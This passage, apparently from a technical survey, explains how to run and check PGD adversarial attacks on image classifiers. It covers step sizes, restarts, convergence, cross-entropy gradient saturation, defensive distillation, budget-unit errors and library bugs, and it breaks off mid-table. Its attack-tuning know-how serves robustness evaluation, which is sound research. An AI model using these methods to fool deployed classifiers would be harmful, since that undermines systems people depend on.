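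In a tiny network with four filters, they traced the cause to one filter that had become an edge detector. It amplified faint noise, so small changes to the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In the deep network, they found no single filter responsible. Both networks had been trained on FGSM images, so they are more extreme cases than naturally trained networks, but they show how closely FGSM's success depends on a stable gradient.

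FGSM still fools about two thirds of the images on a natural CIFAR-10 network because the loss is often nearly linear close to an image, and many images need only a small push in roughly the right direction. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small budgets FGSM often finds nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. In their plots for a few CIFAR-10 images, FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster at first, but PGD always reached a higher loss towards the edge of the ball. As the budget grew, successful changes aligned less and less with the gradient at the original image. Some even pointed against it, so the linear approximation would have predicted a lower loss. The images that survive FGSM are presumably those where the gradient changes direction before the network makes an error. None of these papers tests this image by image on the networks that kept a third of their accuracy, so the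 explanation rests on averages and on similar networks.

### Where the attack ends up

The loss has many local maxima inside the ball, and an attack that climbs the loss could easily get stuck on a poor one. To find out where PGD ends up, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both naturally and adversarially trained networks.

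The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations that led to them were nearly at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Yet the final losses for any one image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers among the 100,000 runs. The attack rarely gets stuck at a poor maximum because nearly all the maxima it reaches have about the same loss.

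The attack reached much higher final losses on the natural networks than on the adversarially trained ones. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error, because the correct class has a probability below one in ten and some other class must have a higher one. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer. If nearly every run on a natural network ends at a high loss, one random start is usually enough to fool it.

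Ten images are a small sample, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient steps don't find. Restarts can also still help despite concentrated losses when images sit near the boundary between right and wrong. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy under PGD-40 from 93.2% to 90.4%.

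Theory offers limited support. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) prove that this kind of iterative attack very probably reaches a local maximum of the loss in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof covers a two-layer network with a quadratic loss, which is far simpler than an image classifier, and it doesn't show that the local maximum is nearly as high as the global maximum.

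### Does PGD represent every gradient-based attack?

Because the losses were concentrated, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would also withstand all such first-order attacks. Similarly, a cryptographic system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

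The conjecture held up well for their own adversarially trained networks. Their strongest PGD attacks left 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) reports that by late 2018 other researchers' attacks had lowered these figures only to 88.79% and 44.71%. Two years later, Andriushchenko and Flammarion still found that PGD with restarts came within about two percentage points of the best attacks submitted to the public challenges for the two networks.

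The conjecture held up less well on other defences. Zhang and Wang's defended CIFAR-10 network kept 68.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 60.6% when the attack used Carlini and Wagner's loss instead. On CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, 46.2% against 30.6%. Both attacks follow gradients within the same ball and differ only in the loss they maximise. The conjecture could be read as applying to one loss at a time, but then robustness to PGD with one loss would not guarantee robustness to first-order attacks in general.

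PGD's fixed step size is another weakness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as suboptimal and notes that it doesn't guarantee convergence. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack and adds momentum, so each step also depends on the previous one. Their AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two different losses and adds two attacks of other kinds, to find adversarial examples that plain PGD misses. PGD is therefore better treated as a strong default than as a substitute for every first-order attack. Against most naturally trained networks, though, plain PGD is enough.

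### How soon the natural network fails

Durgule recorded the whole path of the attack, while most studies record only the final accuracy. He took 3,000 Fashion-MNIST test images that a small, naturally trained network classified correctly. He ran PGD-20 once on each image from a random start, with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025, and noted the first step at which the network misclassified it.

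For the natural network, most failures came immediately after the first update. For the network adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1, failures were spread over many steps. The network adversarially trained at 0.2 still classified a large share of the images correctly after all 20 steps.

One update is enough for most images in Durgule's experiment, even though FGSM also takes a single step and falls short. Unlike FGSM, the first update starts from a random point in the ball and moves each pixel by only a quarter of the budget, a distance over which the gradient is more likely to stay reliable. The result also fits FGSM's success on a majority of images in other experiments. Most images need only a short move in a good direction, and the later steps are for the rest. Durgule's gradient measurements fit this explanation, since on the natural network the gradients at successive steps were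 moderately aligned at first and became less so as the attack went on.

He also found that alignment predicts robustness poorly. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet under attack at a budget of 0.2, the first kept 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. A stable gradient makes a single step better approximate many, but it doesn't ensure that the network will withstand either. Durgule's results come from one small architecture and one dataset, so larger networks on colour photographs may lose accuracy at a different rate.

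## How many steps, and of what size, does the attack need?

Ten steps of PGD are enough to reduce a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero at the usual perturbation budget. On other networks, and at smaller budgets, the result can depend on the number of steps k, the step size α and the number of random starts, and poor settings make a network look more robust than it is.

### How far the attack can travel

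Each step moves a pixel value by at most α, so k steps move it by at most kα. If the attack starts at the original image, a pixel value has to travel ε to reach the edge of its allowed range. If it starts at a random point, the pixel value may begin at one edge and have to travel 2ε to reach the other. The attack can therefore reach the whole ball only if

kα ≥ ε, starting from the original image

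kα ≥ 2ε, starting from a random point

These are minimum distances. Whenever the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel value turns back and uses up some of its travel.

The calculation works because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. If the attack moved in proportion to the gradient instead, kα would not measure how far it gets. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that gradients at the original images are typically too small for such proportional steps to make efficient progress.

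Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2/255, taking seven in training and 20 in their hardest test. Many later papers copy these settings or follow *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which sets the step size α to 2.5ε/k for k steps.

| Attack | Budget ε | Step size | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|
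| MNIST, 40 steps | 0.3 | 0.01 = ε/30 | 1.33ε |
| CIFAR-10, 7 steps | 8/255 | 2/255 = ε/4 | 1.75ε |
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 8/255 | 2/255 = ε/4 | 5ε |
| The 2.5ε/k rule, k steps | any | 2.5ε/k | 2.5ε |

All four can reach the edge from the original image, but the first two can't cross the full width of the ball. On CIFAR-10, seven steps cover 14/255, while the ball is 16/255 wide. A pixel value that starts at a random point and always moves towards the same edge will therefore fall short of it one time in eight.

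The MNIST shortfall looks worse, but it matters less because nearly all MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white and can move in only one direction. Their allowed range is therefore 0.3 wide, and a travel of 0.4 covers it. Only the grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes may need more travel.

Schmidt and colleagues justify their rule by noting that PGD can reach the boundary of the ball from any starting point within k/2.5 steps. In that many steps, the attack can move a distance of ε, which is enough to reach the nearer edge. Crossing to the far edge can take 0.8k steps, so a 20-step attack may spend 16 steps crossing and have four left for corrections. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255, the rule gives a step size of 2/255, the same size that Mądry and colleagues had chosen.

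Under this rule, adding steps makes each step smaller without lengthening the path, whereas if α is fixed, adding steps lengthens the path. The label PGD-100 can mean either, so it doesn't fully describe an attack without the step size.

### Steps that are too short or too long

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows both ways to fail. Its logit margin was m(a, b) = 0.6 − a − 0.2b + 1.5ab, in units where the budget is 1, and the lowest margin was −1.7, at the corner (1, −1). Suppose the attack starts at the original image and takes four steps:

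| Step size | Path | Lowest margin found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1), (0.4, 0) | 0.20 | no error |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0), (0.75, −0.25), (1, −0.5) | −1.05 | error at step 3 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0), (1, −0.5), (1, −1) | −1.70 | error at step 2 |
| 1 | (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) | 0.60 | no error |
| 2 | (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0.60 | no error |

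With four steps of 0.1, the attack moves in useful directions but can travel at most 0.4. The nearest error is about 0.42 away, so no choice of directions could have succeeded, though two more steps would have been enough.

With steps of 1 or 2, extra steps don't help. At (1, 1), the gradient is correct that lowering both pixels reduces the margin, but a full step overshoots the region where that holds, and the gradient at the next point sends the attack straight back. Even after a thousand steps, the network could still appear robust on this image.

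Once α reaches 2ε, every pixel value with a non-zero gradient lands on an edge of its allowed range at every step, so the attack can only jump between corners. In a real image, the gradient keeps its sign for many pixel values, and these stay where they are. The rest keep jumping, and each jump changes the gradient for all the other pixel values.

### Finding a good step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, searched for the best fixed step size for PGD by running it for 150 steps with step sizes of ε/t, for t = 1, 2, 4, 10, 25 and 75. They attacked naturally and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and took the best of ten random starts for each step size.

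A step of ε/10 worked best on average for L-infinity attacks. It crosses the ball's full width of 2ε in 20 of the 150 steps, leaving 130 for refinement. Even the smallest step in the search, ε/75, can cross the ball in 150 steps, so the differences between settings come from how effectively the attack used the distance it could travel. For attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change instead, the best step was ε/4.

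The best step size also differs between networks, so testing only with the one that is best on average can greatly overstate a network's accuracy under attack. The same paper attacks a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 trained with a modified loss but without adversarial training. After Croce and Hein rescaled the network's logits to remove a numerical problem, PGD with steps of ε/2 left 2.5% accuracy. Steps of ε/10, the best size on average, left 12.9%, about five times as much.

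Auto-PGD, which the same two researchers built for AutoAttack, avoids a fixed choice. The user sets only the number of steps, and the attack adjusts the step size as it goes:

1. The first step size is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball.
2. At set checkpoints, the attack looks back over the steps since the last checkpoint. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of them raised the loss.
3. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, provided it didn't already halve the step size there. This stops endless cycles.
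4. After each halving, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack uses the long first stretch to explore the ball and the later, shorter ones to make local improvements. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size falls to ε/8 after step 70 and ε/64 after step 93. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

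This schedule would fix the stuck attack in the two-pixel example. If we ignore the smoothing, the attack would bounce between corners with steps of 2, then again with steps of 1. After the next halving, it would restart from the original image, the best point so far, and find an error after two steps of 0.5.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on four robust networks, running fixed-step PGD for 1,000 iterations at step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss on all four networks, while the fixed-step runs levelled off lower at every step size. When Auto-PGD was given more iterations, its loss rose more slowly but ended higher. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

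A better step-size schedule usually lowers measured accuracy only slightly, though. Across 43 defended networks, the fixed-step attack that most often did best used steps of ε/4 with the same smoothing. With the cross-entropy loss, it left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching the fixed-step attack to Carlini and Wagner's loss lowered the average to 50.42%, a drop about five times as large. Once the step size is reasonable, changing the loss is likely to find more errors than improving the schedule.

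With the cross-entropy loss, however, the best of six fixed-step attacks matched or beat Auto-PGD on 11 of the 43 networks. Most of these 11 had defences that disrupted the gradients, and the extreme step of 2ε worked best against those defences.

### When more steps lower the accuracy

Zhang and Wang varied the number of attack steps against three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. They trained one naturally, one on PGD images and one on images with random changes inside the ball. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255. A dash means they report no figure.

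| Training | Clean | FGSM | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.6 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD images | 85.7 | 54.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| On random changes | 95.3 | 75.7 | – | 29.9 | – | 18.3 |

Ten steps already fool the natural network on every image, so more steps can't lower its accuracy further. Most images also have an adversarial example well inside the 8/255 ball. In the experiments on smaller budgets described below, a natural CIFAR-10 network kept only about 11% accuracy at 3/255. The attack therefore doesn't have to move far or choose its direction precisely.

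The network trained on PGD images loses 0.3 percentage points of accuracy when the attack increases from 10 to 100 steps. The attack seems to have converged, in the sense that more steps of the same kind barely lower accuracy, though 44.8% is still only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

The third network loses 11.6 points between 20 and 100 steps, about 1,160 test images. The attack was still making progress at step 20, and nothing suggests that it had finished at step 100, so the true robust accuracy may be far below 18.3%. If tested only with FGSM, this network would have looked much more robust than the one trained on PGD images. Besides random changes, heavy label smoothing may also have slowed the convergence. Zhang and Wang kept it along with their other training settings, and it trains the network to give the correct class less than full probability.

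The other two datasets follow the same pattern. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network from 47.9% to 46.0% on SVHN and from 22.6% to 22.3% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, the accuracy of the network with Zhang and Wang's defence dropped from 62.9% to 52.0%, which suggests that 20 steps were too few for that network as well.

Even on PGD-trained networks, very short attacks can miss adversarial examples that longer ones find. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy after seven steps and 45.8% after 20. Unlike the 20-step attack, the seven-step attack can't quite cross the ball, which may explain part of the gap. They also plotted the loss during 20 runs of the attack on each image, and it rose steadily before levelling off after a small number of steps.

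"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that increasing the attack from 40 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of its PGD-trained MNIST network from 93.2% to 91.8%. The extra steps probably helped the attack correct its direction rather than move farther, because 40 steps are already enough to move a black or white pixel across its whole allowed range.

### What restarts add

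A restart runs the whole attack again from another random point. An image counts as robust only if every run fails on it. If a single run fools the network on a particular image with probability p, and the runs are independent, then R runs all fail with probability

(1 − p)ᴿ

If one run of the attack has a 10% chance of succeeding on an image, ten runs all fail about 35% of the time, and 100 runs almost never all fail. If the chance is 1%, 100 runs still all fail about 37% of the time. Restarts therefore help most on images where the outcome depends on the starting point. They add nothing where every run succeeds, as on naturally trained networks at the usual budgets.

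To see any effect on a natural network, the budget has to be small enough for some images to survive. Croce and Hein chose such budgets and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset with 150 steps of ε/10. These are the accuracies they measured on natural networks, in per cent:

| Dataset | Budget | 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 74.6 |
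| MNIST | 0.07 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 40.4 |
| MNIST | 0.09 | 16.5 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| MNIST | 0.11 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 56.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 24.3 | 23.3 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

Extra starts had the largest effect on MNIST at a budget of 0.09, where 99 of them fooled the network on another 37 of the 1,000 images. The first nine accounted for 23 of those images and the next 90 for only 14. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, going from one start to ten changed the naturally trained network's accuracy by at most 0.4 points at budgets between 0.5/255 and 1/255.

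A slightly larger budget lowers accuracy far more than extra restarts do. On MNIST, one start at 0.11 leaves 4.0% accuracy, while 100 starts at 0.09 leave 12.8%. Using 100 starts also raises the number of gradient computations per image from 150 to 15,000, and the PGD runs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five budgets took nearly nine hours.

Restarts can matter much more on adversarially trained networks. On the MNIST network trained at a budget of 0.3, using 100 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 87.6% at that budget, and from 32.1% to 13.8% at 0.35. But accuracy on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 30.5% to 29.6% at 8/255, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

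Maini and colleagues used ten restarts for nearly all their attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they urge others to do the same. They observed that restarts help every kind of attack, especially those that don't use gradients.

Even 100 restarts of PGD can miss adversarial examples that another attack finds in one run. Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, while PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. On the natural CIFAR-10 network at 3/255, a single run of FAB left 7.4% accuracy, compared with 8.6% for PGD with 100 starts. On MNIST at 0.09, however, PGD did better than FAB when both had 100 starts.

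### Showing that an attack has converged

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether more steps would have lowered accuracy further. A curve of accuracy against the number of steps is much better evidence, provided it extends well past the number of steps the attack needs to cross the L-infinity ball. An image should count as fooled if the network misclassifies it at any step, even if a later step undoes the error, because every point along the path is within the perturbation budget.

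If accuracy is still falling at the last step, as it probably was for Zhang and Wang's network trained on random changes, the attack needs more steps. If accuracy is flat, the attack may have converged or may be bouncing between corners of the L-infinity ball. Rerunning the attack with several step sizes, such as ε/2, ε/4, ε/10 and ε/25, helps to tell these apart. If the steps are too long, accuracy levels off early at a high value, and if they are too short, it is still falling at the end. When the attack has converged, the middle step sizes give nearly the same final accuracy.

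The next check is to add restarts. If accuracy is noticeably lower with ten starts than with one, the researcher should keep adding starts until accuracy stops changing, and report how many that took.

The remaining images may not be robust even when the curves agree. On the ResNet-110, before the rescaling, PGD left 90.2% accuracy whether its steps were ε/10 or ε/2, because vanishing gradients had stopped both attacks. FAB reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.3%.

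## When does an attack make an undefended network look robust?

The naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier table kept between 0% and 3.5% accuracy under an iterative attack at 8/255. If such a network keeps 30% accuracy in a new test, it could be an exception, but a faulty attack is far more likely. Several common mistakes raise the measured accuracy without producing an error message.

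Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, built six automatic checks for such mistakes. On an undefended Wide-ResNet, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, and none of the checks found a problem. When they repeated the original tests of seven published defences, accuracy under attack was between 32% and 95%. After they corrected the attacks, it fell to between 0% and 9%.

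### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The class probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p(y) equals the total probability of the wrong classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can therefore be written as

∇ₓL = Σ p(i) ∇ₓ( z(i) − z(y) ), summing over the wrong classes i ≠ y

Each term raises one wrong class's logit relative to the correct one, and its weight is the probability of that wrong class. If the logit margin is m, every wrong logit is at least m below the correct one, so

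p(i) ≤ exp(−m)

The weights shrink exponentially as the margin grows. No weight is above 0.05 at a margin of 3, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at 100.

PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic a very small gradient would not stop it. But computers store numbers with limited precision. Croce and Hein point out that once the gradient rounds to zero, its sign is zero too, so the attack has no direction to follow.

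Most attacks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which fails in two stages. In the first, the correct class's probability, p(y), rounds to exactly 1. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so this happens when the wrong classes' total probability drops below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If one wrong class holds nearly all of that probability, the margin at that point is about 17. The weight on the correct class's logit, 1 − p(y), is then computed as zero, while the weights on the wrong classes' logits stay nonzero. The attack still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the correct one, so some pixels may move the wrong way.

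The wrong classes' weights last much longer, because 32-bit numbers can be as small as 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The term exp(−m) rounds to zero at a margin of about 104, or about 87 on hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero. Beyond that, the whole gradient is zero. The same calculation for other formats gives these approximate margins:

| Number format | Correct class's weight becomes zero | All weights become zero |
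|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 104 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 745 |

Real attacks can fail at somewhat smaller margins. For example, if the software averages the loss over a batch of 1,000 images, it divides each image's gradient by 1,000, which lowers the margins in the last column by about 7.

Ordinary networks usually stay well short of the second stage. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, reports that a cross-entropy loss had an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, near unaltered images and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial examples. One millionth is still far too large to round to zero, which is consistent with plain PGD's success on most natural networks. A very confident network could still reach the first stage on some images.

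### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a vanishing gradient comes from defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks robust. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it worked against both FGSM and an iterative attack.

The method trains a network whose logits are divided by a "temperature" T, such as 100, before the softmax. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, with the same division. To produce probabilities close to 0 and 1 despite the division, the second network learns logits about T times larger than usual. At test time, it runs without the division.

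Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of an MNIST network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Increasing a margin of 5 by the same factor gives around 400, far past the point where 32-bit gradients vanish.

An existing attack, which changes a few pixels to produce a chosen wrong label, succeeded on only 0.45% of images against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the logits by T again, along with two other small changes, and it then succeeded on 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. They had tuned it for the distilled network, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it provides no evidence that distillation protected the network.

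FGSM also failed at first because its gradients were almost always zero, but distillation still resisted it after rescaling. Carlini and Wagner say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that they can't explain why.

Pintor and colleagues later used PGD to attack a distilled MNIST network on 100 test digits. Accuracy was 95% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 99% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, because a better step-size schedule doesn't help without a gradient. Accuracy fell to 1% when PGD used the logits directly. The paper gives the budget as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. No classifier can beat guessing at 0.5, so 95% accuracy at that budget would mean the attack had failed.

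### Better losses and rescaled logits

An attacker can avoid the problem by maximising the logit difference itself:

L = max z(i) − z(y), over the wrong classes i ≠ y

This is the negative of the margin. Its gradient gives the leading wrong class a weight of 1, however large the margin is. Carlini and Wagner's loss, which Zhang and Wang used in their tests, works this way. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) in AutoAttack also divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it.

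The DLR loss can also weaken an attack. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that gives nearly equal scores to all classes for some images, which makes DLR's divisor extremely small. Auto-PGD reduced the defence's accuracy to 20% with DLR and to 2% with cross-entropy.

Another remedy is to keep the cross-entropy but divide the logits by a constant first. The highest logit stays the highest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, choose a new divisor at every step. An earlier version of the method divided by the current gap between the two highest logits, which always brings that gap to 1. The newer version picks the gap t that makes the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. For two classes and a correctly classified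 image, the gradient's size is proportional to

t / (1 + exp t)

which is largest at a gap of about 1.28.

Yu and colleagues compared cross-entropy with their own loss on 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. On one network, cross-entropy left 79.1% accuracy and their loss left 40.1%. On the other 14, their loss lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Severe saturation therefore seems to be rare, but it can make a test greatly overstate robustness. Some of the small gains may not come from reduced rounding, because rescaling also changes how the weight is spread among the wrong classes, which would alter the attack's direction even in exact arithmetic.

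### A network that scored 90% because of its scale

The CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 from the previous section shows how much the scale of the logits matters. When Croce and Hein divided all its logits by a million, its accuracy under PGD fell from 90.2% to 12.9%, and a larger step size then lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered the accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling. Pang and colleagues, who had trained the network, reported 31.4% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD with their new loss, and noted that PGD with the cross-entropy loss was much less effective.

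FAB works on the original network because it uses a ratio. At each step, it estimates the L-infinity distance to each wrong class i as

| z(i) − z(y) | / Σⱼ | ∂( z(i) − z(y) ) / ∂xⱼ |

Multiplying all the logits by a million multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the estimate stays the same. FAB's result also shows that the 31.4% Pang and colleagues measured with their own attack was at least 31 points too high.

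### An attack that fails on an ordinary network

Some attacks fail on natural networks for less obvious reasons. Croce and Hein ran the Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA) on a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network with 89.2% clean accuracy. At a budget of 3/255, DAA with 50 restarts left 54.4% accuracy on 1,000 test images, while FAB with 100 restarts left 5.4%. At least 490 of the images on which DAA failed therefore had adversarial examples within the budget.

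DAA can do badly on an undefended network and still do well on an adversarially trained one. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, with perturbations of up to 0.35, DAA left 11.7% accuracy, compared with 13.8% for PGD and 23.8% for FAB.

Croce and Hein don't explain the failure. The steps weren't too short, since 50 steps of ε/10 are enough to cross the ball more than twice. Cross-entropy saturation probably isn't the whole cause either, because PGD used the same loss on the same network and cut its accuracy to 8.6%. Croce and Hein used the original code for DAA but wrote PGD themselves, so the DAA code may not have matched the network.

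When a natural network's accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows, the attack probably isn't using the larger budget. The DAA scores showed this warning sign. Tripling the budget from 1/255 to 3/255 lowered accuracy only from 64.1% to 54.4% under DAA, but from 55.6% to 8.6% under PGD.

PGD can fail in a similar way when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) tested a naturally trained MNIST network on 500 digits, with changes up to a length of 2.5. PGD left 7.8% accuracy with one start and 1.4% with 10,000 restarts, but three other attacks left 0%. On a natural network for German traffic signs, at a length of 0.8, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 23.4% accuracy, while their own attack left 10.8%. The last few per cent of a natural network's accuracy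 may therefore be due to the attack's limits, even after thousands of restarts.

### A budget in the wrong units

Many programs rescale an image before passing it to the network. They subtract the average pixel value μ and divide by the standard deviation σ:

u = (x − μ) / σ

A change of ε in u is a change of only σε in the pixel value x. For CIFAR-10, σ is close to 0.25. If a programmer applies the budget of 8/255 to u by mistake, the pixels change by at most

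0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255

At 2/255, Croce and Hein's naturally trained CIFAR-10 network kept between 21% and 24% accuracy under PGD and FAB. The mistake would therefore make an undefended network seem robust on about a fifth of the images at 8/255. Some CIFAR-10 code instead divides each image by its own standard deviation, which Croce and colleagues report is about 0.21 on average. The true budget is then about 1.7/255 for a typical image, so the score would be even higher.

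The same mistake on MNIST, where σ is about 0.31, shrinks a budget of 0.3 to about 0.09. Croce and Hein's naturally trained MNIST network kept 16.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.09 under a single run of PGD.

To avoid the error, the programmer can divide the budget by σ, which gives about 32/255 for CIFAR-10, or make the rescaling the network's first layer so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values. To check the units, the programmer can convert the attacked images back to the 0-to-255 scale and find the largest change to any value, which should be 8. A largest change of 2 means the budget was applied in the wrong units.

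This test also catches the opposite mistake. If the programmer enters a budget of 8 instead of 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker can replace the whole image, and even a robust network will score close to 0%.

Image files store only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving an adversarial image rounds its pixel values. Carlini and Wagner found that this rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a budget of 0.1 but can undo much smaller changes, so they rounded their images before counting successes.

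### Faults in the attack's code

Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image on the attack's path, even if an earlier image had fooled the network and the last one had not. On a defence that transforms its inputs at random, this fault caused successful attacks on 33% of the images to be counted as failures. It probably matters less on naturally trained networks, where the loss usually keeps rising after the first error.

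Leaving out the sign function is a more serious fault, because the steps then shrink with the gradient. One defence, which adds a detector to an undefended network, was originally tested using PGD without the sign. When Pintor and colleagues replicated that test, accuracy under the attack was 77%. Restoring the sign and doubling the steps to 100 lowered it to 1%.

Another original test used ten steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031 against a group of networks trained to differ from one another. Ten steps add up to at most 0.03, so an attack starting from the clean image could not use the full budget. Accuracy was 48% after ten steps and 0% after 100.

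Several of Pintor and colleagues' checks are easy to apply to any network:

- Compute the gradient for a few images. If it is zero everywhere, the loss has probably saturated or part of the network has no usable derivative.
- Record the best loss found so far at each step. If it improves by more than 1% of its total range during the last ten steps, the attack needs more steps or a different step size.
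- Remove the limit on the size of the change. The attack can then turn any image into one of another class, so if it still fails, it is stuck.

The last check, the unlimited attack, can fail even when the measured accuracy is about right. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, it failed on three or four of ten images. That network kept 55% to 59% accuracy under Auto-PGD on 100 images, close to the 59.5% that AutoAttack gives for the full test set. On the undefended Wide-ResNet, the unlimited attack succeeded on all ten images.

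## How small a change is enough, and are the classes really that close?

A sound attack at 8/255 leaves a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network with almost no correct answers, but the zero doesn't show how much of the budget the attack needed. The minimal perturbation of an image is the smallest L-infinity change that makes the network misclassify it:

ε\*(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖∞, over all valid images x′ with f(x′) ≠ y

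If the network already gets the image wrong, ε\* is 0. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images whose ε\* is larger than ε. It equals clean accuracy when the budget is 0 and never rises as the budget grows.

### Measuring the smallest change

PGD tests one budget at a time. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, point out that it has to start again for every further point on the curve. Croce and Hein's FAB attack looks for the minimal perturbation directly, so one run covers every budget. It works as follows:

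1. Approximate the network by a linear function at the current image, and find the nearest boundary with another class.
2. Compute the closest point on that boundary to the current image, and the closest point to the original image. Move to a weighted mix of the two, overshooting slightly.
3. If the network now makes an error, record the distance from the original, then go back a tenth of the way towards it.
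4. Repeat for 100 steps, then search along the line between the original and the best adversarial example for the exact crossing point.

The third step keeps pulling the search back, so it follows the boundary towards the original image. The result is still an upper bound on ε\*, because FAB may have missed a closer error. With 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took about 3.4 hours for the whole curve, less than half the time PGD needed for five budgets.

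### How quickly accuracy falls

The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of Croce and Hein's naturally trained networks. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The MNIST figures come from PGD with 100 starts, the CIFAR-10 figures from FAB with 100 restarts, and the Restricted ImageNet figures from PGD with ten starts.

| MNIST budget | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 budget | Accuracy | Restricted ImageNet budget | Accuracy |
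|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91.9 | 1/255 | 55.7 | 0.25/255 | 74.6 |
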